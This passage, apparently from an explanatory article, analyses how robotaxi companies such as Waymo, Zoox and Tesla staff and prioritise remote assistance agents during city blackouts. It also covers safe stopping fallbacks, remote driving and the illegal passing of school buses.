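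Companies could also employ enough agents to handle a surge. Answering 300 simultaneous questions within two minutes, at 30 seconds each, would take 75 agents instead of 20. On an ordinary day, they would be busy only 13% of the time. Companies can reduce the cost of idle agents by sharing them between cities, since two cities rarely have blackouts at the same time. Waymo already reassigns work automatically if one of its centres fails. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Senator Markey that it monitors how busy its agents are and can call in more or make fewer robotaxis available. Making fewer robotaxis available limits new trips but does not help a vehicle already stopped at a dark signal.

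The order in which agents answer requests also matters. Smith noticed that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Answering the second vehicle in a line is useless until the first one moves, so agents should start at the front. Waymo told the supervisors that it had created a triage system for operational problems, but it is unclear from the published summary of the hearing whether the system considers which vehicles are blocking others. To do so, it would have to track the whole fleet instead of treating each request separately.

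A slow answer would do much less harm if the vehicle had a safe place to wait. At 50 km/h, a vehicle covers more than 400 metres in the 30 seconds an answer takes, so it will usually reach the junction before the answer arrives. Stopping in a traffic lane is a poor fallback, even if it seems cautious. Smith argues that a vehicle that pauses in a lane where a human driver would not may not qualify as "level 4", the classification for vehicles that can reach a safe stop without human help. But pulling over takes kerb space, and a blackout may require hundreds of spaces in streets that are already full. Pulling over also strands passengers, and each vehicle has to merge back into traffic afterwards.

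Tesla lets its staff drive a stuck vehicle remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, which could clear a junction sooner. But remote driving depends more on a fast and secure connection, which a blackout may also disrupt. Waymo has a more limited tool for moving a stopped vehicle off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, and as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

Checking every answer twice would halve the agents' capacity. In the example, it would fall from 40 questions a minute to 20, which only just meets ordinary demand. Checking only the answers that permit a dangerous action would take less of the agents' time. A mistaken "Yes" about a school bus causes only a short wait, so only a "No" needs a second check. A vehicle could also be programmed never to pass a stopped school bus, whatever an agent says, but it might then wait for hours behind one parked for the day.

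Finally, an operator can withdraw its vehicles when it knows they handle a situation badly. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses are running. Waymo declined and said its software changes were sufficient, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports. Koopman suggests milder measures, such as putting safety drivers back in the vehicles or using bus-tracking apps to route the vehicles away from school bus stops. Withdrawing the vehicles costs the company fares at busy times of day, and passengers may instead travel in cars whose drivers also pass school buses. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January were not Waymos. However, Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's rate of school-bus violations was perhaps ten times that of human drivers.
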